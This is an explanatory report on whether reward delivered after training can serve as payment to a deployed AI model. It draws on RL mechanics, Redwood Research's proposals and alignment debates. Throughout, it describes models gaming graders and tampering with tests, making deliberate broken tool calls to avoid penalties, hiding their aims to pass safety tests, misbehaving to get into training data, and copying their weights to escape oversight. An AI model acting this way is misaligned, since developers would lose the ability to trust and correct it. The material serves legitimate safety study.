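# Whether reward delivered outside training can count as payment to an AI system

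## What reward is in training, and what changes after deployment

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reinforcement learning. A grader gives each of the model's outputs a number called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more common. Some AI safety researchers worry that this could produce a reward-seeker, a model that picks its actions because it expects them to bring high reward, whether or not they do what the developer wanted. One suggestion is to give reward-seekers the reward they want while people are using them, as long as they behave well. But most models are no longer being trained by then, and it isn't obvious that a reward is worth anything to a model if it isn't used for training.

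### How a reward changes a model

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. They later use reinforcement learning, which works on whole answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, asks it for responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating can come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, from a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests, or from users pressing a thumbs-up button.

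Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole family of methods on the policy-gradient rule, whose simplest form fits on one line:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \times r \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is a direction: it specifies how far to turn each weight, and which way, to make that same output more likely next time. The reward $r$ multiplies it, and the step size $\alpha$, a small positive number, keeps the change modest. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 doesn't move them at all, and a negative reward moves them the other way, so that the output becomes rarer. Reinforcement is the name for the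 effect of an update that makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. (Most working methods first subtract a comparison value from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage.)

Tab, a model in the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, works on this principle. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Suppose, much more simply than in the real system, that one weight sets the chance of showing a suggestion along the usual S-shaped curve, that the chance is now 50%, and that the step size is 1. The gradient of the log-probability of showing a suggestion is then 0.5. An accepted suggestion moves the weight by 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which raises the chance of showing one next time to about 59%. A rejected suggestion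 moves it by −0.125, which lowers the chance to about 47%. Over many updates, these changes cancel out if programmers accept one suggestion in four. The model learns to show suggestions more often if the acceptance rate is higher than that, and less often if it is lower.

The model doesn't read the 0.75 at any point in this arithmetic. The training software applies it as a multiplier after the output is finished, and the model receives it only in the sense that its weights are different afterwards. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on what the number stands for. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training, in which the reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

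### From a finished task to a changed model

When a model works through a long task in many steps, a single reward often covers all of them. The actions that share one reward make up an episode. Take an episode in which a model has to repair a bug in a program. Between the repair and any lasting consequence for the model lies a chain of six links:

1. The model does the task: it repairs the bug.
2. The grader reaches a verdict: the tests pass.
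3. The training software records a number, say 1.
4. The update uses that number as its multiplier.
5. The weights change, and repairs of this kind become more likely.
6. The developer puts the changed weights to use, in the next round of training and eventually in a product.

A model could come to value any of these links, meaning only that it picks its actions by their expected effect on that link. One model might care about the grader's verdict or the recorded number, another about having its behaviour reinforced, and a third about being the version that the developer releases. Researchers use the term fitness-seeker for any model that aims at reward, reinforcement, selection or something else closely tied to being favoured by training.

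During training the three models would be very hard to tell apart. Each would try to pass the tests, because passing leads to a high reward, the reward leads to an update, and the update shapes the weights that the developer later uses. So each fixes the bug, or tricks the tests if they are weak enough. The policy-gradient rule uses the output and its reward but not the reason for the output, so three models that produce the same output for different reasons get the same reinforcement. High rewards are therefore no evidence about which link in this chain a model came to value.

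The first two links in the chain separate fairly often, when a grader approves of work that nobody wanted. OpenAI's faulty update, for example, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this signal, which can favour agreeable answers, helped make the model flatter people. Such episodes can show that a model has learned to seek the grader's approval at the expense of the task, but they don't separate the grader's verdict from anything later in the chain.

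Breaks further down are rarer, and less informative than one might hope. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which covers the training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent. When Composer made an invalid request to read a file or run a command (a broken "tool call"), the training pipeline used to discard the episode. Composer came to produce broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor then began to count broken calls as failures. This doesn't show that Composer cared about its score, because discarding an episode removed both the score and the training update. The behaviour may not even need a motive, since each penalty for an honest failure lowers the probability of similar outputs, and the lost probability has to go to other outputs, including broken calls.

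The last link, from updating a model to using it, can also break. Jackson and colleagues test every updated Composer and deploy it only if the results are good, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model on April 28, 2025, four days after the rollout started. But when a set of weights goes unused, so does whatever it learned. The weights people end up using come from updates that somebody calculated, applied and kept, so nothing in their training rewards a model for distinguishing a number that leads to an update from one that doesn't.

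### What is missing once the weights are fixed

Deployment is the use of a model for real work, during which developers usually hold the weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a frontier model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember its user, the model is reading notes stored in a separate database, as it would any other text. Praise, or a message reading "reward: 1", can change what an instance (one running copy of the model, in one conversation) does next because the text becomes part of its input, but the effect lasts only for that conversation. The multiplier in the policy-gradient rule scales a change to the weights, so it affects every later conversation that uses the new weights.

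Ordinary deployment keeps the first of the six links. Often nobody grades the work, and when somebody does, the score may only be shown on a dashboard. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should go on learning, points out that many of them still get a reward signal after learning stops, as when a coding assistant's makers measure how often users accept its suggestions. A developer could easily restore some of the missing links, since running a grader and storing its score takes almost no effort, and calculating an update and then discarding it takes only some computing. Deploying the updated weights is a bigger step because it changes the product.

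### Cases in between

Much deployment falls between these two conditions, because developers keep some conversations and train later models on them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. By default, it excludes content from business customers and from the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by October 8 of that year whether to let Anthropic train future Claude models on their chats and coding sessions. It also excluded commercial and API use. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can train its generative models on chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on, and human reviewers read some of the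 chats and suggest better answers.

All three companies may train on a conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists another exception for conversations flagged by Anthropic's systems for safety review, which the company may use to train models for its safeguards work. So an instance in a consumer chat generally can't tell whether its conversation will be used in training, while an instance answering an API call has good grounds to think that its conversation won't be.

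Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this material the companies use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the experience that models gather in deployment as discarded, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the laboratories are "throwing away the most valuable data". The companies may well train on far fewer chats than they have permission to use.

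When a developer does train on old conversations, the update arrives weeks or months later and usually shapes a successor. There may be no explicit reward, but selecting a conversation for training can in effect reward it, even if nobody scored it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) starts from a small open model, Qwen3 4B, trains the next generation on a curated selection of its work on planning problems, and repeats. Within five generations, the model solved more than twice as many problems as at the start. Training on the kept work raises its probability and leaves the rest alone, which is roughly what the policy-gradient rule does with a reward of 1 for everything kept and 0 for everything dropped. The paper describes this as an implicit reward function that can be difficult to control when users' behaviour does the selecting.

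Models that train while people use them are at the far end of the range. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. When Jackson and colleagues described the system, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took between one and a half and two hours. Composer's cycle takes about five hours, including the tests before release. For these models all six links hold during ordinary use, and a reward from a user's reaction in the morning can change the released model by the afternoon. Cursor calls its approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

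### The proposal to satisfy cheap preferences

The question of whether reward can be payment came up with a proposal made in 2026 by Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should give AI systems nearly everything they want that is cheap to give, as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control and the gifts don't make it much less useful or encourage more ambitious aims. Mallen compares these preferences to hunger, which threatens no one while people can eat without stealing. A system that already has what it wants gains less by seizing power or helping someone else seize it, and has something to lose if the developer catches it. It also has a reason to admit what it wants. Mallen's biggest hope is that a model whose reward is already secure will stop gaming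 its graders on work that people can't easily check, such as safety research, and try to solve the actual problem. Developers would offer the model real choices until they found a payment it values about as much as, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would then give it that payment after each task in deployment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

Mallen doesn't expect this to hold for systems vastly more powerful than people, and concedes that satisfying a model's harmless wants could leave its behavior driven by any hidden ambitions it has. For less powerful systems, reward is the leading candidate for payment because it costs so little, but the cost depends on which link the model cares about in the chain from score to deployed weights. If it wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can arrange that without changing the deployed weights.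 If it wants real weight updates, Redwood Research considers that fairly cheap too, as long as the model doesn't mind whether the updated weights are ever used for the important work. Mallen lists a desire for influence over the deployed weights as hard to satisfy.

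## What must hold for reward to count as payment

Mallen's proposal treats reward as something like a wage. The developer promises it, the model does its work, and the number follows. An ordinary wage meets five conditions so easily that people rarely think about them, but a reward could fail any of them:

1. There is a recipient.
2. The recipient values the reward enough to give up something else for it.
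3. The recipient can expect the reward at the time when it acts.
4. The reward arrives.
5. The developer gives the reward in return for something, and would otherwise withhold it.

None of the conditions requires consciousness, though Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) points out that the subject is hard to discuss without picturing a person. Whether an AI system could enjoy a reward may matter a great deal to what people owe it, but a developer who wants cooperation needs only that the prospect of reward influences the system's choices.

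Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, sets a similarly low bar in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026). A system qualifies if it behaves better when people offer it a deal, and if its behaviour depends on whether they keep their side of the deal or seem likely to keep it. Rocks, calculators and ants don't qualify, but a model with muddled goals that shift from one conversation to the next might.

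Value and expectation come in degrees, and they multiply. Take a model that wants one cheap thing and nothing else. Score getting all it wants as 1, and getting caught or cheated as 0. The developers offer a sure payment that the model rates at $U$, say 0.99, and the model thinks they'll keep their promise with probability $c$. Cooperating is then worth $c \times U$ to it. Trying to seize what it wants is worth $p$, its chance of success. So the model cooperates as long as

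$$p < c \times U$$

which is the rule in Redwood Research's satiation proposal. If $c$ is 0.9, the model turns down any plot with less than an 89% chance of working. If $c$ is 0.1, a 10% chance is enough to tempt it. The developers may be equally honest in both cases.

### Reinforcement, gifts and instructions

A payment works only on a system that wants something, whereas a training update changes behaviour even in a network with no aims. A payment also influences an action because the recipient expects it beforehand, while reinforcement comes after the action and influences what later instances do. An unexpected update is therefore reinforcement without payment, and a promised reward that doesn't change the weights could be payment without reinforcement.

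People often confuse reward with payment. In 2025 OpenAI used a comparison with human behaviour to explain reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) objected that the people in OpenAI's example already want money, whereas the model doesn't start out wanting reward and training just updates it.

A gift is closer to payment, since the recipient may value it and count on it, but the giver asks for nothing back. Pan notes that if developers satisfy a model's cheap wants unconditionally, they have little or nothing left to bargain with. She also thinks it may be immoral to attach conditions when the wants cost almost nothing to satisfy.

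Under Mallen's proposal, a model loses its reward if developers catch it undermining them. That condition makes the reward a payment, but a payment for not getting caught, since a model that could undermine its developers unseen would receive the same reward either way. Mallen compares the problem to training a hungry dog, which works hard for food while the trainer is watching but is less useful out of sight or near a spilled bag of biscuits. For work that people can't check, he suggests that developers might do best to drop the performance bonus and rely on whatever helpfulness the model has. The reward would then pay only for good conduct.

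Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), is also sceptical of paying AI systems for their labour. He expects most of the benefit of a deal to come from a few pieces of information, especially about how far a model's aims differ from what its developers intended. He prefers to negotiate terms if the AI is able to, and otherwise suggests a standing commitment to repay any AI that helps without an agreement, so that it doesn't regret having helped. That commitment can only influence a system that knows about it, or at least suspects that people would behave this way.

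An instruction can also look like an offer. A prompt that promises ten points for a correct answer may get better answers because the model has read plenty of text in which high stakes go with careful work, and because it infers from the promise that the user cares about accuracy. An experimenter could test whether the points themselves matter by keeping the wording the same and varying whether the model has good reason to believe that anyone will award them. If the model does just as well when it's sure that nobody will, the promise was only working as an instruction. Pan allows that some deals could look like "garden-variety prompt-engineering", except that the people making the offer follow through.

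### A score that arrives after the last word

Suppose a developer truthfully tells a model that a grader will score its work after the task and store the score in a log. The model repairs a bug and stops. A minute later, the grader records a score of 1. Nobody uses the score to update the model, and the instance that did the work never sees it because it has already finished.

That 1 didn't exist yet when the instance acted, so nothing the instance did can have depended on it. But the expectation of a good score could have influenced its choice between repairing the bug and rigging the tests. The instance would have acted the same way if the developer deleted the log entry the next day, or if the developer had been lying all along and the model believed the lie.

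An instance never sees the reward it earns in training, so a reward-seeker there would have to act on expected reward. If a score given in deployment can't be payment because the instance never sees it, then reward in training can't be payment either, and the idea of a model that works for reward would make no sense in either setting.

During training, when a model expects reward for behaviour that the grader marks down, the updates make that behaviour rarer, so the model's expectations have some chance of staying in line with what graders do. With fixed weights, this correction doesn't happen, and the model could go on expecting rewards that nobody gives.

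People act for the sake of things that they'll never see. A parent who buys life insurance is paying for something that happens after the parent's death. The post *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* has a stranger example. It suggests giving an AI a desire for a tungsten cube to be on the desk of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and writes this out as a formula:

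$$\text{utility} = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.231t} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{cube on desk at time } t]\, dt$$

The term in brackets is 1 while the cube is there and 0 while it isn't, and the exponential makes each year count for about 21% less than the one before. A cube that stayed forever would be worth 1/0.231, or about 4.3, with half of that coming in the first three years. The AI needs a belief about the cube and a reason to think that its behaviour affects whether the cube stays, but it doesn't need a camera in the office.

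Mallen tried a more practical version by offering Claude Opus 4.6 a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 more for doing well on a question about the Stamp Act. In one of two samples the model reluctantly took the offer, and Mallen gave the $55 to GiveDirectly. Since the model mostly denied having preferences, this isn't good evidence that the money motivated it. But if it did care about the charity, the instance didn't need to see the transfer for the donation to count as payment.

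Delivery can't affect conduct that is already over, but without it the arrangement is a swindle, however well the model behaved. Delivery also affects what later instances have reason to believe, if they can find out about it. Mallen wants developers to keep their promises visibly, even in experiments. Finnveden suggests making real arrangements and showing the AI evidence of them, such as emails and video. He thinks actually doing a small favour is probably easier than faking all the evidence.

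One reader of Finnveden's notes doubted that an AI could ever rely on such evidence, since developers can wipe its memory and rerun the experiment. Finnveden replied that an AI should always allow for deception, but that cooperation is worth the risk if payment looks likely enough. Pan adds that if humans can make the AI believe anything, its decisions will do it little good, so it should plan for the case in which the world is broadly as it seems. This argument rules out total scepticism, but an AI that accepts it could still seriously doubt a particular promise.

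### The objection that nobody receives the reward

So far this report has assumed that the model receives its reward. Sam Ringer disputes this in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). In the usual picture of reinforcement learning, a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting, and the dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer argues that a model, if it were conscious, would instead wake up with no memories, do some things and fall unconscious, then wake up again with no memories and slightly different inclinations. At no point would it receive a biscuit. He compares training to a breeding programme in which someone tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually this produces dogs that sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit.

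Even if reward has a recipient, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives reason to doubt that the recipient wants it. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Imagine a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen its habits of recognising trash, picking it up and so on. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to deal with trash, which it has learned to care about. An offer of button presses wouldn't interest this robot, and it might even have reason to refuse.

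Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. Before paying a model in reward, a developer needs to know roughly whether the model would make that choice. If the model only wants its code to work, it gets nothing from a reward of 1 logged for broken code.

Ringer is right that training doesn't give the model anything. But he is wrong to infer, from the model never seeing its reward, that its learned goal obviously won't be to get more of it. A model that has read about reinforcement learning can form beliefs about its reward and act on them, just as the cube-loving AI can act on beliefs about a desk. Ringer also concedes that training could produce a model with a goal of its own that closely tracks the overseer's scores, and that such a model really would want to score highly by its internal measure.

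Reward can leave open which goal a model learns in training. In a video game called CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Training had favoured going to the coin and going right equally, because both earned the same reward. By the same logic, if doing the task always brings the highest reward, training doesn't favour models that seek reward over models that aim to do the task.

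Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that the behaviour users want and the behaviour that earns the most reward usually do differ. Suppose that an honest solution passes the tests on 95 of 100 programming tasks, and that the tests are wrong on the other five. A model that always does what the user wanted scores 95. A model that works out what the tests will accept can score 100, and the training updates favour it on those five tasks. Christiano therefore expects training to select for choosing actions by their expected reward, at least in models that understand their situation well. Finnveden made a similar point about training on human ratings, where a model can almost always score slightly higher by considering what the rater will like.

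Turner answers that selection for a result doesn't guarantee a mind that aims at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who care about friends and food. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes added that a model's aims may settle early, before the wrong tests have made much difference, and that training can favour one kind of model for reasons other than its score. So a lot depends on how often and how soon the task and the reward diverge.

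Turner has since moved some way towards his critics. In 2022 he argued partly from timing: a system learns to care about trash or mazes long before it has any idea of reward, so reward comes too late to become its main aim. He no longer endorses this argument for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes thinks about how to get reward, updates can strengthen that thinking. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one without influences such as explicit instructions or stories about AI.

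By 2025 language models were reward hacking often enough that people asked Turner whether they had proved him wrong, and he said they hadn't. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code is trying to pass the tests in an unintended way, but it needn't care about the number that the training software records. When Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value, because a model that writes about "reward" may just mean doing well, may be copying a phrase from stories about AI, or may be treating reward as a step towards some other goal.

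One reply to Turner accepts most of this but describes the hacking differently. It argues that OpenAI's o3 seems to want to solve the task, but that its idea of solving the task includes tampering with tests, and so is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant. That would make o3 a partial fitness-seeker, even if it wouldn't tamper with the reward signal itself. For payment, Turner's distinction matters more than whether o3 counts as a fitness-seeker. A model that wants to pass tests might value a set of passing tests, and reward hacking alone gives little reason to think that it would accept a bare number instead.

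### Who receives the payment

If a model does value reward, a developer still has to know whose reward it values. It may value the reward for its current episode, which needn't match a conversation, as Mallen points out in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). Some developers train a model to do a task and then, for a separate reward, to confess whether it cheated. The task and the confession are two episodes even if they appear in one transcript, so a reward-seeker writing the confession has nothing to gain by protecting the score for the task. Conversely, several conversations that share one reward are a single episode, and an instance in one of them would be working for a score that depends on all of them.

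The recipient could be even smaller. In basic policy-gradient training, the reinforcement of each action depends on its return, the total of the rewards from that point on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an episode has two actions, the first brings a reward of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and there's no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The first action's return is 1 and the second's is 0.8. A model that cares only about the return on its current action no longer cares about the 0.2 when it takes the second action. With a single reward at the end, which is standard for language models, every action has the same return, so this model behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. Payment at the end of a task would work for both kinds of model.

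The recipient could also be much larger. Anders Woodruff and Mallen distinguish on-episode reward-seekers, which care only about reward on the current episode, from beyond-episode ones, which care about reward for some wider self, such as every copy that shares their weights. They think a model might start out with the wider view because the text it learns from usually treats an AI as one character with one name, and because developers often train a consistent personality into all its instances. In one experiment, researchers had a model write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, and it reasoned about how to weaken them, though the detector wouldn't apply to its own episode. Woodruff and Mallen call this weak evidence, because the researchers had deliberately turned the model into a reward hacker.

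Other parts of training push towards the narrow view. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might leave a trick out of its confession so that other instances could keep using it, and lose reward for the confession as a result. Or it might neglect its share of a programming project to help another instance. When episodes affect each other like this, updates work against the wider aim. Little current training has this structure, but Woodruff and Mallen expect it to become more common.

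But under this pressure, a model could learn to hide its wider aim instead of losing it, giving up some reward during training to avoid being changed. Such a model would be more likely to pass the developer's safety tests. Woodruff and Mallen doubt that near-future models will be good at hiding their aims this way. They also think a model's idea of itself is easy to change, so turning a beyond-episode reward-seeker into an on-episode one may take only a small update.

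Their tentative odds for near-future deployments are 55% for on-episode reward-seekers, 20% for beyond-episode ones that don't protect their aims from training, and 25% for beyond-episode ones that do. These odds assume the model is a reward-seeker, and they rest on two researchers' judgement rather than measurement. Even so, a 45% chance that a reward-seeker cares about reward beyond the episode is too high for a developer to design payments only for the on-episode kind.

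An on-episode reward-seeker is easier to pay than a beyond-episode one. The developer can pay it in full by the end of each episode, and can offer different payments on different tasks to see which ones the model prefers. A reward promised to some future copy would be worth nothing to it. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants rewards after the episode ends, perhaps for years. Finnveden imagines AI systems that want their original data centre to go on logging high rewards forever. However reliably a developer had paid such a system so far, most of what it wanted would still lie in the future, so it would have a reason to seek control over whoever was going to run the data centre.

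## Whether "reward" means anything when no training follows

To pay a reward-seeker at the end of each episode, a developer has to know what would count as reward on an episode that changes no weights. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of his short posts, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave reasons to think that nothing clearly would. He was arguing against predictions that AI systems will seize power to get reward, such as the one in *Without specific countermeasures*, a Cold Takes essay in which Ajeya Cotra imagines a company training a very capable model. Paul Christiano replied, and Alex Turner joined in. None of them was discussing payment, but a developer can pay a deployed model in reward only if the model has some idea of what counts as reward in deployment.

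### Ngo's objection and Christiano's answer

Ngo's argument has four steps:

1. Reward is a concept from training and doesn't apply outside it.
2. Even within training, its meaning depends on the algorithm.
3. A model that valued reward everywhere would have to stretch the concept to situations that contain none, with odd results. Whenever people used it without meaning to reward it, its main priority would be to convince them to add the episode to the training data.
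4. People would notice a model behaving like that.

He concluded that models will probably learn other goals first. (A model might not try to get into the training data if it expected a reward below zero, but Ngo pointed out that the zero point is arbitrary.)

Christiano rejected the first step. Suppose a developer trains on a random sample of the conversations that people have with a model, say one in a thousand. The other 999 receive no reward, but the developer could run the same grader on any of them to find out what reward it would have received if sampled. Christiano said that developers already train on samples like this, and that a model could plausibly suspect it even when they don't. So he thinks a reward-seeker would naturally aim for whatever would bring the most reward if the developer trained on the episode.

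Cotra also appeals to practice. In her story, the company keeps training the model on the work of its deployed copies, so reward never stops. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the same essay, she grants that it isn't philosophically clear what reward an action in deployment "would have" earned. But she expects developers to keep giving rewards in deployment, especially when a model isn't doing what they want, and she thinks this makes the meaning fairly clear.

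Asking what an episode would have earned in training works best for consumer chats, where a model can't tell whether its conversation will end up in a training set. It works less well for API traffic that companies promise not to train on, because one has to imagine a different company policy as well as the conversation being selected for training. The question still has an answer, but the answer depends on which of the company's graders one imagines.

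Christiano accepted Ngo's second step, that reward means different things under different algorithms, but thought it made little difference. As far as he could see, every version ends with the model grabbing power or with bad behaviour that people would train away. Ngo offered exceptions. A model that wants the highest possible proportion of the available reward might rewrite its training to look only one step ahead, collect a perfect score for that step and stop. One that dislikes low rewards on the particular computers used in training might destroy those computers. One that wants to impress the critic, the part of some training systems that predicts reward, might rewrite the critic so that it always predicts high reward. Christiano answered that each of these models still does something harmful, even if it doesn't care about holding on to power.

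That may settle the matter for someone predicting a takeover, but not for someone trying to pay a model. Ngo's models would want different things from a developer. One would want a flattering prediction, and another would be content if certain machines never logged a low score. Timing also matters. Cotra points out that if developers catch a model cheating and retroactively change its reward, the model may learn to care about its score after all revisions. A high score logged at the end of a task would be worth less to that model unless the developer also promised not to change the score later.

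Cotra and Ngo ended up closer than they began. Cotra put the chance that a model would care about some version of reward at about 50%. Ngo came to consider it plausible that a model would value reward for its own sake on the current episode, but remained sceptical that models would want reward on a larger scale. Models that want reward on the current episode are easier to pay, so Ngo's doubts weaken the proposal less than they first seem to.

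### A model that can get itself into training

In Ngo's best counterexample, a developer credibly tells a model that nobody will train on its data unless it misbehaves badly. Ngo argued that if this model maximises reward on the condition that the episode appears in training, it will misbehave just enough for the episode to be included.

Let $q(a)$ be the chance that the developer trains on the episode if the model takes action $a$, and $R(a)$ the reward that the episode would then get.

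| Action | $q(a)$ | $R(a)$ | $q(a) \times R(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Misbehave just badly enough | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Misbehave more | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that maximises the reward it will actually receive chooses the action with the highest value in the last column, so it misbehaves a little. Ngo's model does the same because it counts only the rows in which training happens. A model that maximises the reward an action would earn if the developer trained on it regardless uses only $R(a)$, and it behaves well.

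Christiano replied that training favours looking only at $R(a)$. If the model misbehaves to get into the training data, the misbehaviour gets a low reward, and the update makes it rarer. The model learns to ignore its effect on whether the developer trains on the episode, and to do what would get a high reward if the developer did. (He wrote "low reward" here, evidently by mistake.) He admitted that no English sentence neatly sums up the resulting behaviour. It seemed clearest to him that a model won't learn to sacrifice reward for a better chance of getting into the training data.

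This is right if the developer samples at random, because $q$ is then the same for every action, and ranking actions by $q \times R$ gives the same order as ranking them by $R$. When the model can influence $q$, the reply needs an extra assumption. In Ngo's case, good behaviour never enters the data, so all the updates come from misbehaviour. Their direction depends on the comparison value that the developer subtracts from the reward. If that value is 0.5, slight misbehaviour has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and becomes rarer. If it is 0, the advantage is +0.3, and the update reinforces the misbehaviour.

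The assumption can fail, as it did when Composer made broken tool calls that got its likely failures discarded. If an honest failure earned −1, being left out of the data was better, because it was worth 0. Composer's tool calls kept episodes out of the training data, whereas Ngo's model acts to get them in, but in both cases the updates favoured changing $q$. So Christiano's conclusion holds for random sampling, and for selective sampling in which misbehaviour reliably scores below the comparison value. Developers who collect bad episodes to correct them would normally make sure that it does.

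Ngo's case isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic's exception for conversations flagged for safety review is a mild version of it. If a deployed model did care about $q \times R$, a promise to train only on bad conversations would give it a reason to make conversations go badly. A high score on a good conversation would not matter to it, because nobody would train on that conversation.

On Christiano's reading, a developer can't really give a model reward. The reward an episode would have received depends on the output and the grading rule, and recording a reward of 1 in a log afterwards changes neither. The developer can only change the rule it would have applied and convince the model that it has done so.

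### A copy that outlives the laboratory

Turner raised a harder case, in which an AI copies its weights and current state to a server somewhere else, and then the original laboratory blows up. The machine that stored its reward is gone, and nobody is training the AI. Turner asked what the reward is now. Imagining that the random selection had gone the other way doesn't help, because there is no selection. Christiano agreed that reward is ambiguous in some situations and defended his reading only for the typical deployment episode, where one can imagine a different selection. Turner accepted that the question makes sense there.

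Other readings of reward do give answers for the copy, but the answers conflict. If reward is a number in the laboratory's own database, the copy can never receive any more. If any register of the right kind counts, the copy can build a new one and fill it. If reward is the mark the laboratory's graders would have given, the copy's reward is probably low, since they wouldn't have approved of the escape.

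Whether reward counts outside training also affects what a model could hope to gain by escaping instead of cooperating. Cotra expects that, under most readings of "reward", a powerful enough model would do best by seizing whatever process determines its reward. Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), points to an obstacle. If a reward-seeker starts an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, the copy presumably believes that no training will follow, so it's unclear why it would help the instance that started it, or do anything in particular. Mallen doesn't rely on this, because the first instance could plan around the problem, and the copy might help out of habit. Still, a model that isn't sure whether stolen reward would count has less reason to steal it.

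Developers could also settle the meaning of reward in advance. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes teaching a model to want a good score on its current task, where the score is a function of its output that the developer sets. During reinforcement learning, this function computes the reward. In deployment, the developer can set the score just by stating it, because nothing has to store the result. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as modelling a grader and acting on what it seems to reward. This definition also applies in deployment, since the grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation's scorer in testing or a monitor in deployment. A model that learned either concept could understand an offer of reward without considering whether any training will follow. Developers don't know whether existing models learned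 anything like these concepts.

### Models that condition on being in training

Even if reward has a clear meaning in deployment, a model may not care about it there. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes two ways a fitness-seeker could respond to evidence that it's in deployment. A conditioning fitness-seeker acts as if it's in training, however strong the evidence against this. It considers the most likely way it could still be in training and does what would work best in that case. A non-conditioning fitness-seeker cares about reward in proportion to its credence that it's in training. As it grows surer that it's in deployment, its other motives have more influence on what it does.

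Christiano used the word "conditioned" differently. He asked whether a model would give up reward for a better chance of being in the training data, while Mallen asks how much a model wants reward compared with everything else it wants. A model could ignore its influence on what is sampled for training, as Christiano predicts, and still lose interest in reward when it believes that nothing is being sampled.

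One way to write the difference is to let $q$ be the model's credence that it's in training, now the same for every action, and $M(a)$ how well an action serves its other motives:

$$V_{\text{non-conditioning}}(a) = q\,R(a) + M(a) \qquad V_{\text{conditioning}}(a) = R(a) + M(a)$$

Suppose rigging the tests would get a reward of 1 in training and an honest repair would get 0.8. The model also slightly prefers to help its user, which adds 0.1 to the honest repair. The conditioning model compares 1 with 0.9 and rigs the tests, even if it's practically certain that no training will follow. The non-conditioning model compares $q$ with $0.8q + 0.1$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to training following. It rigs the tests when $q$ is above 0.5 and repairs the bug when $q$ is lower.

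A non-conditioning model may wrongly conclude during training that it's in deployment, slack off and score worse. This is a reason to expect conditioning, since the updates would favour a model that never slacks off. Redwood Research adds that this pressure could be weak. In the example, if nothing in training ever made the model more than half sure that it was in deployment, the two models would rig the same tests and earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only when real deployment gave stronger evidence than training ever had.

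Suppose the developer promises a bonus of 0.3 for good conduct on an episode that nobody will train on. The bonus is worth nothing to the conditioning model, because the model plans only for cases where training follows. Even if the bonus arrives on time and in full, it can fail as payment because the recipient doesn't value it.

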